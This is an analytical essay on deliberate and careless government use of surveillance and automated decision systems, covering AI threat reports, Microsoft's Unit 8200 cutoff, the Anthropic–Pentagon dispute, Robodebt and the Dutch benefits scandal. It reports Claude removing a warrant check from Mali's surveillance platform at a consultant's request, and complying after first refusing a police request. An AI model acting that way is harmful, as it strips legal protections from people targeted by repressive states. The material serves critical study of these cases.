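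Frightening people into obedience works only if obeying makes them safer. Suppose a town has 100,000 residents, of whom 2,000 oppose the government, and the police can detain 1,000 people. If the police make no mistakes, an opponent has a 50% chance of arrest and everyone else has none. If half the arrests are mistakes, an opponent's chance falls to 25%, and about 0.5% of the others are arrested too. If the police choose entirely at random, everyone faces a 1% risk and keeping quiet makes nobody safer. Vague rules can still make people cautious, as Hoffman argues, because people stay well away from anything that might be forbidden, but arrests that have nothing to do with behaviour give them no reason to do so.

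Other errors harm the government directly. A missed bomber is as serious for a dictatorship as for a democracy, and searching through thousands of harmless people leaves fewer officers to look for one. The authorities in Xinjiang also wanted workers to travel for the sake of the economy, and a false alarm at a checkpoint could keep someone from a job. When the platform flagged students and government officials, the June 2017 bulletin described them as "difficult to handle". Too many alerts can also wear out the police. The official who admitted faking his checks said that "nobody is doing this work properly" and that his colleagues all wanted to leave.

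## Language models and cloud services in the hands of repressive users

The police platform in Xinjiang came from a state-owned contractor and ran on police servers, so no independent company could watch how officers used it or switch it off. But security agencies also use general-purpose products, such as language models and cloud computing, which the supplier often runs on its own machines. The supplier can then cut customers off and see some of what they do, though how much it can see depends on the product.

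| What the customer uses | What the supplier can usually see | What the supplier can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| A language model on the supplier's computers | The requests and the answers | Access to the model |
| Cloud storage and computing | Who is paying, for which services and how much capacity, but not the contents | The services, though the customer may move its data elsewhere |
| A model the customer has downloaded | Nothing | Nothing |

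### What state-linked accounts asked for

Most public evidence comes from *threat reports*, in which AI companies describe accounts they have banned. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have both published cases of state surveillance. The companies choose which cases to publish, and outsiders cannot read the conversations.

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes accounts, probably belonging to people in China, that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a social media monitoring tool and to fix its code. The users claimed that the tool sent live reports on protests in the West to Chinese security services, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT “Seem to Originate from China”*.

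In October, OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) described more cases. One user wanted project plans and promotional material for a tool to scan social networks for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. Another, probably connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of journeys by "high-risk" people linked to Uyghurs. ChatGPT did no monitoring in either case, and OpenAI could not confirm that any government had used the tools. Other users asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government, or who had organised a petition in Mongolia. The model found only public information, which answered neither question. OpenAI thought these cases looked like individuals using ChatGPT rather than institutions adopting it.

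Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July 2026, and these look institutional. A local state security bureau in China used Claude to write daily briefings on dissidents abroad, then turned the procedure into a manual for its staff. Another Chinese operator seems to have done the work of a team of analysts, compiling files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong practitioners. The files listed scandals and other possible leverage.

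Anthropic linked 16 accounts to two units in Iran working with paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. The other used Claude to build surveillance tools, including a browser extension disguised as a prayer-time guide that collected people's identities from social networks.

The largest system was in Mali. A single consultant, probably based in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to build the state intelligence service a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain surveillance records. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant check from the part of the software that writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters.

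These cases show that one person with a subscription can now do engineering that would once have required a team at a small intelligence service. They don't prove that state use grew between 2025 and 2026, because the two companies have different customers and may look for different things. Anthropic also describes its cases as the most notable it found, not as typical misuse.

### Reaching people abroad

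People who flee a repressive state are usually beyond the reach of its police, but the state can still target them online. Freedom House, an American group, defines *digital transnational repression* as governments' use of digital technology to intimidate and silence dissidents in exile and diaspora communities. In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) examine what language models add to it. All three are researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital surveillance, and all their cases come from Anthropic's report. The news site anoni.net summarises their argument in *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026).

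Language models are thought to help repressive users mainly by lowering the cost of spying on exiles. This used to take linguists, trained analysts and software engineers, and a model can now do some of their work. Diaspora communities leave a great deal of information on social media, messaging apps and their organisations' websites, which a model can quickly turn into a report on who knows whom, where someone lives and what might make them vulnerable. Once staff have built a routine around the model, a few people can run it every day. One Chinese contractor's system processed between 15 and more than 30 foreign news articles a day and scored them for political sensitivity.

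The results can also support action on the ground. The Chinese security bureau that wrote the manual asked for the gathering point, route and end of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Another Chinese operator, who knew no Arabic, used Claude to write to people in Syria and try to recruit them as informers on Uyghur fighters in the new Syrian army. China considers these fighters terrorists, and many governments would spy on an armed group they saw that way, but the same operator also singled out targets with relatives still in Xinjiang and planned to flood social networks with complaints against exiled Uyghur journalists.

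Pundyk and colleagues note that Anthropic's report does not show that any of this reconnaissance led to a physical attack. Reconnaissance can do harm even without an attack. In their earlier interviews, people who had faced digital threats from abroad described fear and isolation, and some had censored themselves or given up campaigning.

### Terms of use and refusals

A supplier can first try to prevent such uses through its terms of use. Anthropic's usage policy forbids using its services for surveillance and profiling without consent, or to violate civil liberties. A state security bureau is unlikely to give up a project because of such a clause, but the clause gives the supplier grounds to act later, and its engineers can use it to decide what to train the model to refuse.

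Refusals work best when a request reveals its purpose. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. The model refused. About two weeks later the same person asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The campaign seems to have achieved little, as the most popular meme OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views.

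Claude refused to produce a weekly report for a user linked to Chinese police, but after the user tried again, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to "control". In another Chinese case, Claude complied over many sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly".

The Iranian case shows a harder problem, because the intended use of a program is seldom clear from its code. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but complied with many of the requests for surveillance software. Suppose a customer asks for help collecting public posts, sorting them by opinion and plotting them on a map. A train company studying complaints might ask for this, and so might a police force looking for the organisers of a strike. If a model treats all such requests alike, it must either refuse the company or help the police. Refusals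 also don't prevent careless use. The officer who got an imaginary football match from Copilot had no harmful purpose to detect.

### Watching accounts

The supplier can learn more from an account's whole history than from one request. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four ways the company finds misuse: detection software, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who the user was. Companies also alert each other to misuse. Anthropic found an account producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics after OpenAI told it about similar activity on ChatGPT.

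Few accounts belong to repressive states, so even a good detector of state surveillance mostly flags other users. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 1,000 of a supplier's 100 million accounts do surveillance for such states. A detector that flags 90% of those accounts and only 0.1% of the rest will flag 900 surveillance accounts and about 100,000 others. Many of the wrongly flagged accounts might belong to reporters and human rights researchers, who follow the same protests and write about the same people.

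Pundyk and colleagues recommend looking for combinations of tasks instead of obvious keywords. An account that monitors social media, works out where people are, lists their vulnerabilities and guesses their politics is much more suspicious than one that does only one of these things. A detector for this combination that flagged one innocent account in 100,000 would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Even if it caught only 600 of the 1,000 accounts it was meant to find, more than a third of its flags would be right, and staff could check all of them.

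All this requires the supplier to watch its own customers. According to The American Prospect, Anthropic already tracks some people through a "person-of-interest process" and reports threats to American police. CIVICUS Lens' *AI Governance* (2026) reports that OpenAI faces 38 lawsuits in a US federal court accusing it of failing to warn police about a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people in British Columbia. Those cases concern violence by individuals, but they give companies a strong reason to watch customers more closely and keep more records. A repressive government might then demand or steal those records to find its critics among the customers.

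### Bans, and models that nobody can withdraw

Anthropic banned the accounts in every surveillance case it described. Where the activity reached beyond its own service, it also shared identifying details with other companies and the authorities as appropriate. A ban can prevent the most harm if it comes early. Anthropic says it caught one commercial surveillance vendor at the pilot stage, after the vendor had prepared more than 255 fake social media accounts, and found no evidence that the vendor had used them against real people.

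The consultant in Mali had used Claude to design the surveillance software, but the finished platform runs on local computers with other models. Banning the account therefore ended Claude's help with the design but did not stop the surveillance. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Axios that the company has seen users switch to open-source models when its safeguards or bans became too much trouble (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026).

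Such a model is a file that anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer cannot see the requests or close an account, and a user with some technical skill can often retrain the model to stop refusing. State-linked operators were using downloadable models well before the Mali case. The monitoring tool in OpenAI's first case apparently ran on Meta's Llama model, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Accounts Misusing ChatGPT for Surveillance and Influence Campaigns* (2025). The operators behind the campaign against Takaichi ran the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines.

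Developers could stop releasing such models, but the people whom states target also have good reasons to want them. An exiled journalist who runs a model on her own laptop doesn't have to trust a foreign company with her sources. Suppliers of hosted models still have some influence. The Malian consultant chose Claude for the engineering although other models were good enough to write the dossiers, which suggests it was better at the harder work. Stricter refusals during the engineering might have delayed the platform or made it less effective.

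Many operators also use several suppliers, so each company sees only some of their work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes users who appeared to divide their work between several models. Banning an operator does little for the people it has already profiled, who may never find out that they were profiled. Google and Apple warn their users about attacks by states, but people whom the police profile with Claude may never have used it. Pundyk and colleagues therefore want AI companies to preserve evidence and to warn whole communities in languages and formats that those communities can understand. By 8 November 2026, anoni.net had found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI.

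### How Microsoft cut off an Israeli unit

A supplier loses little by banning an anonymous account. Ending service to an important government customer is harder, and the supplier may not know it has a reason to.

In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Sources in the unit told the reporters that the system had helped it prepare air strikes.

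Microsoft had already reviewed the military's use of its products and announced in May 2025 that it had found no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. After the August story, Microsoft said it had not known that the unit was collecting civilians' calls and ordered a second review with an outside law firm.

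The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own accounts, internal documents and emails, and did not open the unit's files because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. They found that Israel's defence ministry was using AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands, which supported parts of The Guardian's story. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled a set of services for a unit of the ministry, including some storage and AI products. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Smith credited the reporters with information that Microsoft could not have obtained without breaking its privacy commitments. The Israeli military said that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data, which appears to conflict with Microsoft's own records.

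The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings, up to 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands within days of the first story and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft continued to sell other services to the Israeli military. The unit therefore probably lost time and money because of the decision but kept the recordings.

Microsoft could have discovered the calls sooner by inspecting its customers' data, but hospitals and newspapers also keep confidential files on Azure and would not want them inspected. It could have asked more questions without reading any files, because a supplier knows when an intelligence agency buys an enormous amount of storage, and its engineers often help set it up. Microsoft acted only after people inside the unit had talked to journalists. Sources in the Russian or Chinese security services would take a much greater risk by doing the same.

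### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Unlike Microsoft, which cut off its customer, Anthropic faced action from a customer in 2026. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused.

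President Trump and Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk to national security. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business.

The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objects to a supplier restricting what it may lawfully do. Anthropic wanted binding assurances and argues that the government is punishing it for disagreeing. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the company believes the principle affects every federal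 contractor.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two legal powers, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful and called the government's record "slim". On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" to conclude that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. Both majority judges had stressed at an earlier hearing how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

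On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still going on in mid-November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take it because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The designation remains in force unless the full court reverses the ruling that upheld it.

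### Should a company decide what a state may do?

Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating its military policy. The serious objection behind the insult is that elected officials and courts should decide how much surveillance is acceptable in a democracy, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. An army also has to know that its tools will work. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) complains that the San Francisco judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

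A company's refusal to sell something does not stop a government from buying it elsewhere or building it. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the department could also have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement. The department instead used a rarely invoked law to label Anthropic a security risk. Someone can therefore think that Anthropic should have accepted the department's terms and still object to the penalty.

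A rule that suppliers must allow all lawful uses by every government would also require them to help with repression that is legal where it happens. Chinese law lets officials punish people for "abnormal" beards, and a Russian court fined Nikolay Glukhin for standing in the metro with a cardboard figure. If the rule covered only democracies, suppliers would still have to judge which governments qualify.

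This reply is weaker when only a few companies make the best models. If all of them refused the same use, their policies would be almost like laws that nobody voted for. Companies can also change their policies, as Anthropic did when it loosened its terms for national security customers. And the surveillance clause at the centre of the dispute mentions only Americans, although an American intelligence agency may be at least as interested in people elsewhere.

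Legislation could address much of the objection. If Congress banned mass domestic surveillance, the ban would bind the department whichever model it used, including a downloaded one, and a company could no longer waive the ban to win a contract. Legislation would help less in Mali, where the law already required a court order and the consultant had the software built to get around that requirement.

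## Cases that contain both carelessness and intent

The consultant in Mali left unusually clear evidence of intent by asking Claude to remove a warrant check. Public agencies rarely leave such evidence, and in a large agency the person who makes a mistake may never meet the person who hides it. Robodebt began with a careless calculation, but it lasted until 2019 partly because officials deceived people who could have stopped it.

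### How Robodebt got past the lawyers

Australia's Department of Human Services devised and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare law and policy. In late 2014 Social Services' lawyers advised that averaging a person's yearly income might not be lawful, because the law required officials to use what the person earned each fortnight. Policy staff added that the resulting debts could be wrong. Officials who read this advice, before anyone had received a false debt, could no longer say that the problem was unforeseeable.

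In February 2015 Human Services told ministers in a briefing paper that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, signed the paper on 20 February and agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes. A few days later Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, told Malisa Golightly, her counterpart at Human Services, that Human Services could not change how it calculated income without legislation.

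On 27 February Mark Withnell, a general manager who worked under Golightly, told two Social Services officials that a revised plan would not use averaging. He then had a colleague make cosmetic changes to the proposal. The version that went to a Cabinet committee did not mention averaging and stated that the new approach would "not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The committee approved it on 25 March. It was one of 51 proposals from the same portfolio that ministers had to deal with in about six weeks of budget meetings.

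In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) found that Withnell had deliberately misled Social Services, which amounted to serious corrupt conduct. He denied having known that the plan still relied on automatic averaging. The NACC rejected this mainly because Human Services could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year by hand, while the proposal promised about 867,000 over three years, and because the projected savings of A$1.2 billion depended on the department averaging the income of everyone who didn't reply. Withnell had helped to write the proposal and knew how few staff there were.

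Withnell's motive seems to have had little to do with welfare recipients. Witnesses described Golightly as a frightening manager who bullied her staff, and the NACC thought the most likely explanation was that Withnell "gave up insisting on integrity in favour of a quieter life". Two of his colleagues honestly believed the plan was lawful, because officers had long used averaging as a last resort when an investigation failed to establish someone's fortnightly income. They overlooked the importance of investigating first.

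Those colleagues were probably negligent. Withnell deliberately deceived Social Services to get the plan approved, but there is no evidence that he wanted people to receive false debts. He seems to have been reckless about that harm, since he knew about the legal advice.

### How Robodebt survived an investigation

By the end of 2016 newspapers were reporting complaints about the debts. In January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, began an inquiry. Wilson met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January but did not mention the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman later asked for legal advice on averaging, Social Services sent the 2014 advice together with a newer, more favourable opinion. Its covering message, which Wilson approved, falsely claimed that Human Services had adjusted the scheme in response to Social Services' concerns. A Royal Commission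 found in 2023 that the newer opinion was wrong and that its author had been under pressure.

In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was lawful. The Ombudsman might have reached the same conclusion with accurate information, but Wilson evidently feared otherwise. The scheme continued until November 2019, two months after the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of it were unlawful.

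The NACC found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Wilson said she learned on 15 January 2017 that Human Services was using averaging. The NACC reasoned in part that a senior official who had just discovered such a deception would have been outraged and reported it to her superior, but Wilson joined Human Services the next day in defending the scheme. Her lawyers called this an unproven assumption about how senior officials behave, and pointed out that she had immediately asked for legal advice.

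They had a point, because people often hide their anger at work. The case against Withnell, which rests on staff numbers and savings, is stronger than this part of the case against Wilson. But the false statement in the covering message is much harder to explain, because by then Wilson knew Human Services had not made the adjustments.

Anyone who kept the scheme going despite knowing about the 2014 advice and the 2017 complaints was at least reckless. Some may have acted with knowledge, if they understood that false debts were practically certain. Beach, the judge who approved the latest settlement, considered the legal case against officials stronger for 2017 onwards than for 2015. By 2017, tribunals had repeatedly rejected averaged debts. Officials who had seen only the Ombudsman's report had a better excuse, because an independent investigator had told them the scheme was lawful.

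### Two inquiries into the same six people

The Royal Commission had referred six people to the NACC in a sealed chapter of its report. The NACC at first declined to investigate, but reconsidered after its inspector found that the agency's head had mishandled a conflict of interest. A deputy commissioner then held 35 days of private hearings and reached much narrower conclusions than the Royal Commission.

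| Person | Royal Commission, 2023 | NACC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | Deliberately misled a Cabinet committee | Corrupt: deliberately misled Social Services, but may not have meant to mislead Cabinet |
| Serena Wilson | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | Corrupt: intentionally misled the Ombudsman |
| Catherine Halbert, Social Services official | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | Not corrupt |
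| Annette Musolino, Human Services' chief lawyer | Dishonestly withheld legal advice in 2017 and overstated the scheme's legal basis in 2018 | Not corrupt |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Took part in misleading Cabinet and hid the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman | Not corrupt |
| Scott Morrison, minister | Allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask an obvious question | Not corrupt |

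The two bodies differed partly because they asked different questions. The NACC had to decide whether individuals had been corrupt, which in these cases meant dishonest, and it agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of how the departments ran the scheme. But the two also disagreed about the facts. The consultancy PwC finished a report on the scheme but never handed it over, and Human Services still paid its final invoice of A$469,622. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had told PwC not to deliver the report. The NACC decided that Golightly had probably given that instruction without Campbell. Golightly died before either inquiry, so she could not give her side.

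The Royal Commission and the NACC also disagreed about Morrison. He had read in February 2015 that the plan needed legislation, and the proposal he took to Cabinet in March stated that it did not. The Royal Commission thought he should have asked why. The NACC replied that ministers had to rely on their departments' final advice, and that departments often changed their minds while developing a policy. It thought that if he had asked, officials would probably have told him that they now understood better how the plan complied with the law. That may well be true, but his question might also have led someone to write the reasons down and have a lawyer check them.

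Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the result, expressed sympathy for the victims and blamed officials for giving ministers inaccurate advice. He also said the NACC had shown that his evidence about averaging was "not untrue", which goes further than its findings. The NACC found that officers had long used averaging as a last resort, but did not decide whether anyone had told Morrison this before the Cabinet meeting, as he had testified.

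Neither Withnell nor Wilson is likely to face trial. The NACC can compel people to answer questions, but prosecutors cannot use key admissions from its investigation in a criminal court. The NACC concluded that the remaining evidence would not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

### A nationality field in a Dutch fraud model

Withnell and Wilson hid what a flawed system did, whereas the Dutch tax office deliberately built a discriminatory assumption into its system. In 2013, the office began using a "risk classification model" to decide which applications for the childcare benefits it paid should be checked by staff. The model scored each application for the risk that it was inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and that applicants without it received higher risk scores.

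The model learned from earlier cases and changed its own scoring over time. Staff who received a high score for a family could not see what had caused it. They suspended the family's benefit and asked for more evidence, but when parents asked what was missing or wrong, the tax office often refused to say. The office also had to show that its fraud work paid for itself, which gave it a reason to recover as much money as it could, whether or not the accusations were true.

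Parents could have to repay a large sum at once because of a missing signature or a late payment of their own share of the fees. Under an "all or nothing" reading of the law, a family that had paid slightly too little could lose its benefit for the whole year. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year and the benefit covers five-sixths of what the family spends. The family receives €10,000 and owes the other €2,000, but pays only €1,500. Under a proportionate rule, the benefit would fall to five-sixths of €11,500 and the family would repay about €417, rather than the full €10,000 it must repay under the all-or-nothing rule.

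The tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Some could no longer pay their rent or mortgage and lost their homes. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021. The Dutch Data Protection Authority had found in July 2020 that the office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the office €2.75 million. Amnesty International called the use of the model racial profiling.

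The harsh rules and the model did different kinds of damage, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 10,000 families apply, 1,000 of them without Dutch citizenship. In each group, one family in five has made a small mistake, and any family whose mistake is discovered is ruined. The tax office has time to check 1,000 families.

| | Families without Dutch citizenship | Dutch families | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
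| Applicants | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Ruined if staff choose files at random | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Ruined if half of the checks fall on non-Dutch families | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The number of ruined families is the same whether or not the checks are biased. But with biased checks, the risk of ruin is 10% for a family without Dutch citizenship and about 1% for a Dutch one. Half of the mistakes that staff discovered would also come from the tenth of applicants without Dutch citizenship, which could seem to confirm the suspicion behind the bias. A milder law would have saved most families from ruin even with a biased model, though it would not have made the checks fair.

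Amnesty describes the model as a small but important and underreported part of the scandal. It argues that the use of nationality shows what the people responsible assumed about foreigners. Somebody chose that input, so the unequal treatment was deliberate, but the tax office was trying to catch fraud and did not set out to ruin honest parents. By the definitions used here, this was careless deployment that included deliberate discrimination. European discrimination law generally does not require victims to prove that an agency meant to harm them.

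### The call to stop profiling

In May 2026 the Dutch state commission against discrimination and racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme) called on the government to stop its current uses of data-driven profiling. The term covers any selection of citizens by shared traits or behaviour that officials derive from data. Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the inquiry, told the University of Amsterdam (2026) that nobody had convincingly shown that such profiling works. He also cited the student finance agency DUO, which disproportionately selected students with a migration background for checks on their living allowance.

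The commission suggests random checks, or checking everyone where possible. Ghebreab says research has found random sampling at least as effective as profiling. That is unlikely to be true of every model, because a good one should find more errors per check than random sampling. But an agency still needs some random checks, because without them it cannot tell how many errors its model misses.

The commission's final report in June proposed ending the profiling of citizens (NL Times, 2026). The commission would allow profiling in future if the government first showed that it was effective and did not discriminate. The government has been reluctant to adopt even milder measures. Although parliament had asked for it, the home affairs minister refused to make public bodies use the commission's discrimination test, a self-assessment that takes four group sessions (DutchNews, 2026).

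### Health and tax records in immigration enforcement

An agency can also collect accurate data for a good reason and then give it to officials who use it against the people it describes. In 2025 the US government began using health and tax records to find immigrants for deportation. Many of those people had given the government their addresses to get medical treatment or pay taxes.

In June 2025 the federal health department gave immigration authorities data on Medicaid enrollees in several states. A July agreement gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) access to records covering about 79 million people. Twenty states sued. In August Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily barred the government from using those states' data for immigration enforcement, because the agencies had dropped a longstanding policy against it without properly explaining why. In December he ruled that the law clearly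 allowed the agencies to share basic details, such as addresses, of people who were in the country unlawfully. He continued to block them from sharing medical information and data on citizens and lawful residents.

Tax records have stronger legal protection. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) must keep them confidential, but it may disclose some information for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. The requesting agency must already have the person's name and address, which makes it harder to use the records to locate people. In April 2025, the government agreed on a procedure for ICE to make such requests. In May, Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the agreement because, as written, it followed the law.

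ICE then asked for the addresses of 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied about 47,000. In November Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly suspended the sharing after finding that the IRS had probably shared the addresses illegally. In February 2026 the IRS admitted in court that it had disclosed addresses in thousands of cases where ICE had not supplied a proper address. The litigation continued in 2026.

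The government argued that immigration law entitles ICE to information that other agencies hold about where immigrants live. Its best argument is that when the state has lawfully ordered someone to leave, it should not have to ignore that person's address in its own files. Chhabria's December ruling partly supports this. The main argument against it is that people rely on confidentiality when they fill in the forms. If they stop seeing doctors or filing tax returns, the harm will extend well beyond the people ICE is looking for.

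The government chose this new use openly, so its intent is fairly clear. It is harder to say whether that intent makes it deliberate misuse, because the same transfer of data can both help enforce lawful deportation orders and frighten immigrants away from hospitals. The failure to check ICE's requests looks more like carelessness. Computers can match a million names far faster than clerks can, but they will also repeat an unlawful disclosure thousands of times if nobody has programmed them to reject incomplete requests.

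### What could show intent in an institution?

An agency's staff may know different things and want different things. Withnell knew that the plan still used averaging, while Cabinet ministers could have stopped the plan but relied on what officials told them. Investigators will usually not find one person who had full knowledge, full authority and a wish to do harm.

An investigator would naturally start with records of warnings. The 2014 advice shows what officials could have known, but the investigator also has to establish who read it. Budgets can be more revealing, because an agency has to plan for what it expects to happen. A department that promises 867,000 reviews without the staff to do them has in effect planned to skip the investigations. Design choices are also useful evidence. The nationality field in the Dutch model would show that somebody had decided to treat foreigners as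 riskier, even if every official denied it.

Concealment is easier to misread. It suggests that someone feared discovery, but Wilson probably feared blame for a failure, which is different from wanting the failure. An agency's response to a credible complaint may be better evidence of intent. An agency that does not want to accuse innocent people can check a few hundred cases and stop if many are wrong. If it repeatedly refuses to run such an easy check, it is reasonable to infer that it has accepted the harm, though not that it wanted it.

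Hindsight can make this test unfair, because large agencies receive thousands of complaints and many are mistaken. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the 2021 ruling on the first Robodebt settlement, Justice Bernard Murphy wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually to be preferred to a conspiracy as an explanation. That was sensible on the evidence he had, but the Royal Commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. An investigator should therefore be slow to rule out intent when the agency under suspicion controls most of the evidence.

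One alternative is to add together everything an agency's staff knew and treat it as the agency's own knowledge. This would stop an agency from escaping responsibility by keeping its lawyers and programmers from sharing what they know. But it could attribute to the agency a guilty state of mind that none of its staff had. That would be a poor basis for punishing anyone, though it may be a fair one for making the agency pay compensation.

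### Should compensation depend on intent?

The Robodebt victims received their money in stages, and only some of it depended on what officials knew. The government had no legal right to the repayments it had collected, so it had to refund them whether or not anyone had acted in bad faith. A further A$475 million in compensation came after the Royal Commission's documents allowed lawyers to allege *misfeasance in public office*. This requires proof that an official knew an act was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and also knew of or was recklessly indifferent to the harm it would cause. The government settled, so no court ruled on the allegation.

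The victims had suffered the same harm before anyone published those documents. They got the extra money partly because a new government took office in 2022 and set up a Royal Commission. If the previous government had won the 2022 election, many victims might have received only their refunds and the 2021 settlement. Compensation should not depend on this kind of luck, particularly when the defendant holds the evidence.

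There are good reasons for some limit on compensation. Taxpayers fund it, and an agency that had to pay for every honest mistake might become too cautious to recover real overpayments. Intent can also make an injury worse, because learning that officials lied is more upsetting than learning that they miscalculated, and courts can award additional damages for this. A reasonable compromise would be to refund unlawful debts and compensate people for proven losses regardless of officials' state of mind, and to require proof of intent or recklessness only for additional damages and for punishing individuals.

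The new Australian settlement partly works this way, although obtaining it took an allegation of misfeasance. Under the terms Beach approved, people who lost money to an averaged debt can take a fixed payment of A$1,750 without further proof of harm, or ask for an individual assessment, which may bring much more but requires evidence. People who had an averaged debt but paid nothing towards it can get A$1,000 if they show that it harmed them. The court expects the last individual payments in July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

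The Dutch government also chose a fixed payment, announced in January 2021. Amnesty International objected that the payment took no account of individual circumstances and offered no effective redress for discrimination. A parent the model had selected partly for being foreign would get the same sum as one selected for other reasons.

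## Safeguards for each path

Compensation cannot give people back the years they spent fighting a false debt, so most rules on AI try to prevent the harm instead. A common argument holds that carelessness and misuse need different kinds of prevention. It has three premises:

1. A careless deployer wants the right result, so it will make use of warnings, training and checks.
2. A deliberate misuser wants to control or hurt people, so it will ignore those measures or turn them to its own ends.
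3. If a deployer will not restrain itself, only someone it does not control can stop it.

On this view, the right response is to help careless agencies and oppose malicious ones. The argument is about half right. Its main weakness is an overly favorable view of careless agencies, as a dispute over home care in Arkansas shows.

### The Arkansas home care algorithm

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their professional judgment to decide how many hours of home care a disabled or elderly person on Medicaid should get. The state then replaced their judgment with an algorithm. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by a Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyer who fought the change, says that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts. For people with conditions such as cerebral palsy and quadriplegia, the cuts ranged from 20% to 50%. Some developed bed sores because nobody was there to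 turn them.

State officials defended the change by saying that the old system invited favouritism and that the new assessment was "much more objective", according to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, an article on the site of IHPI, a University of Michigan health policy institute. They also said many people had gained hours. Recipients replied that the state had shown no evidence of favouritism and could not produce figures for the gains or losses in hours.

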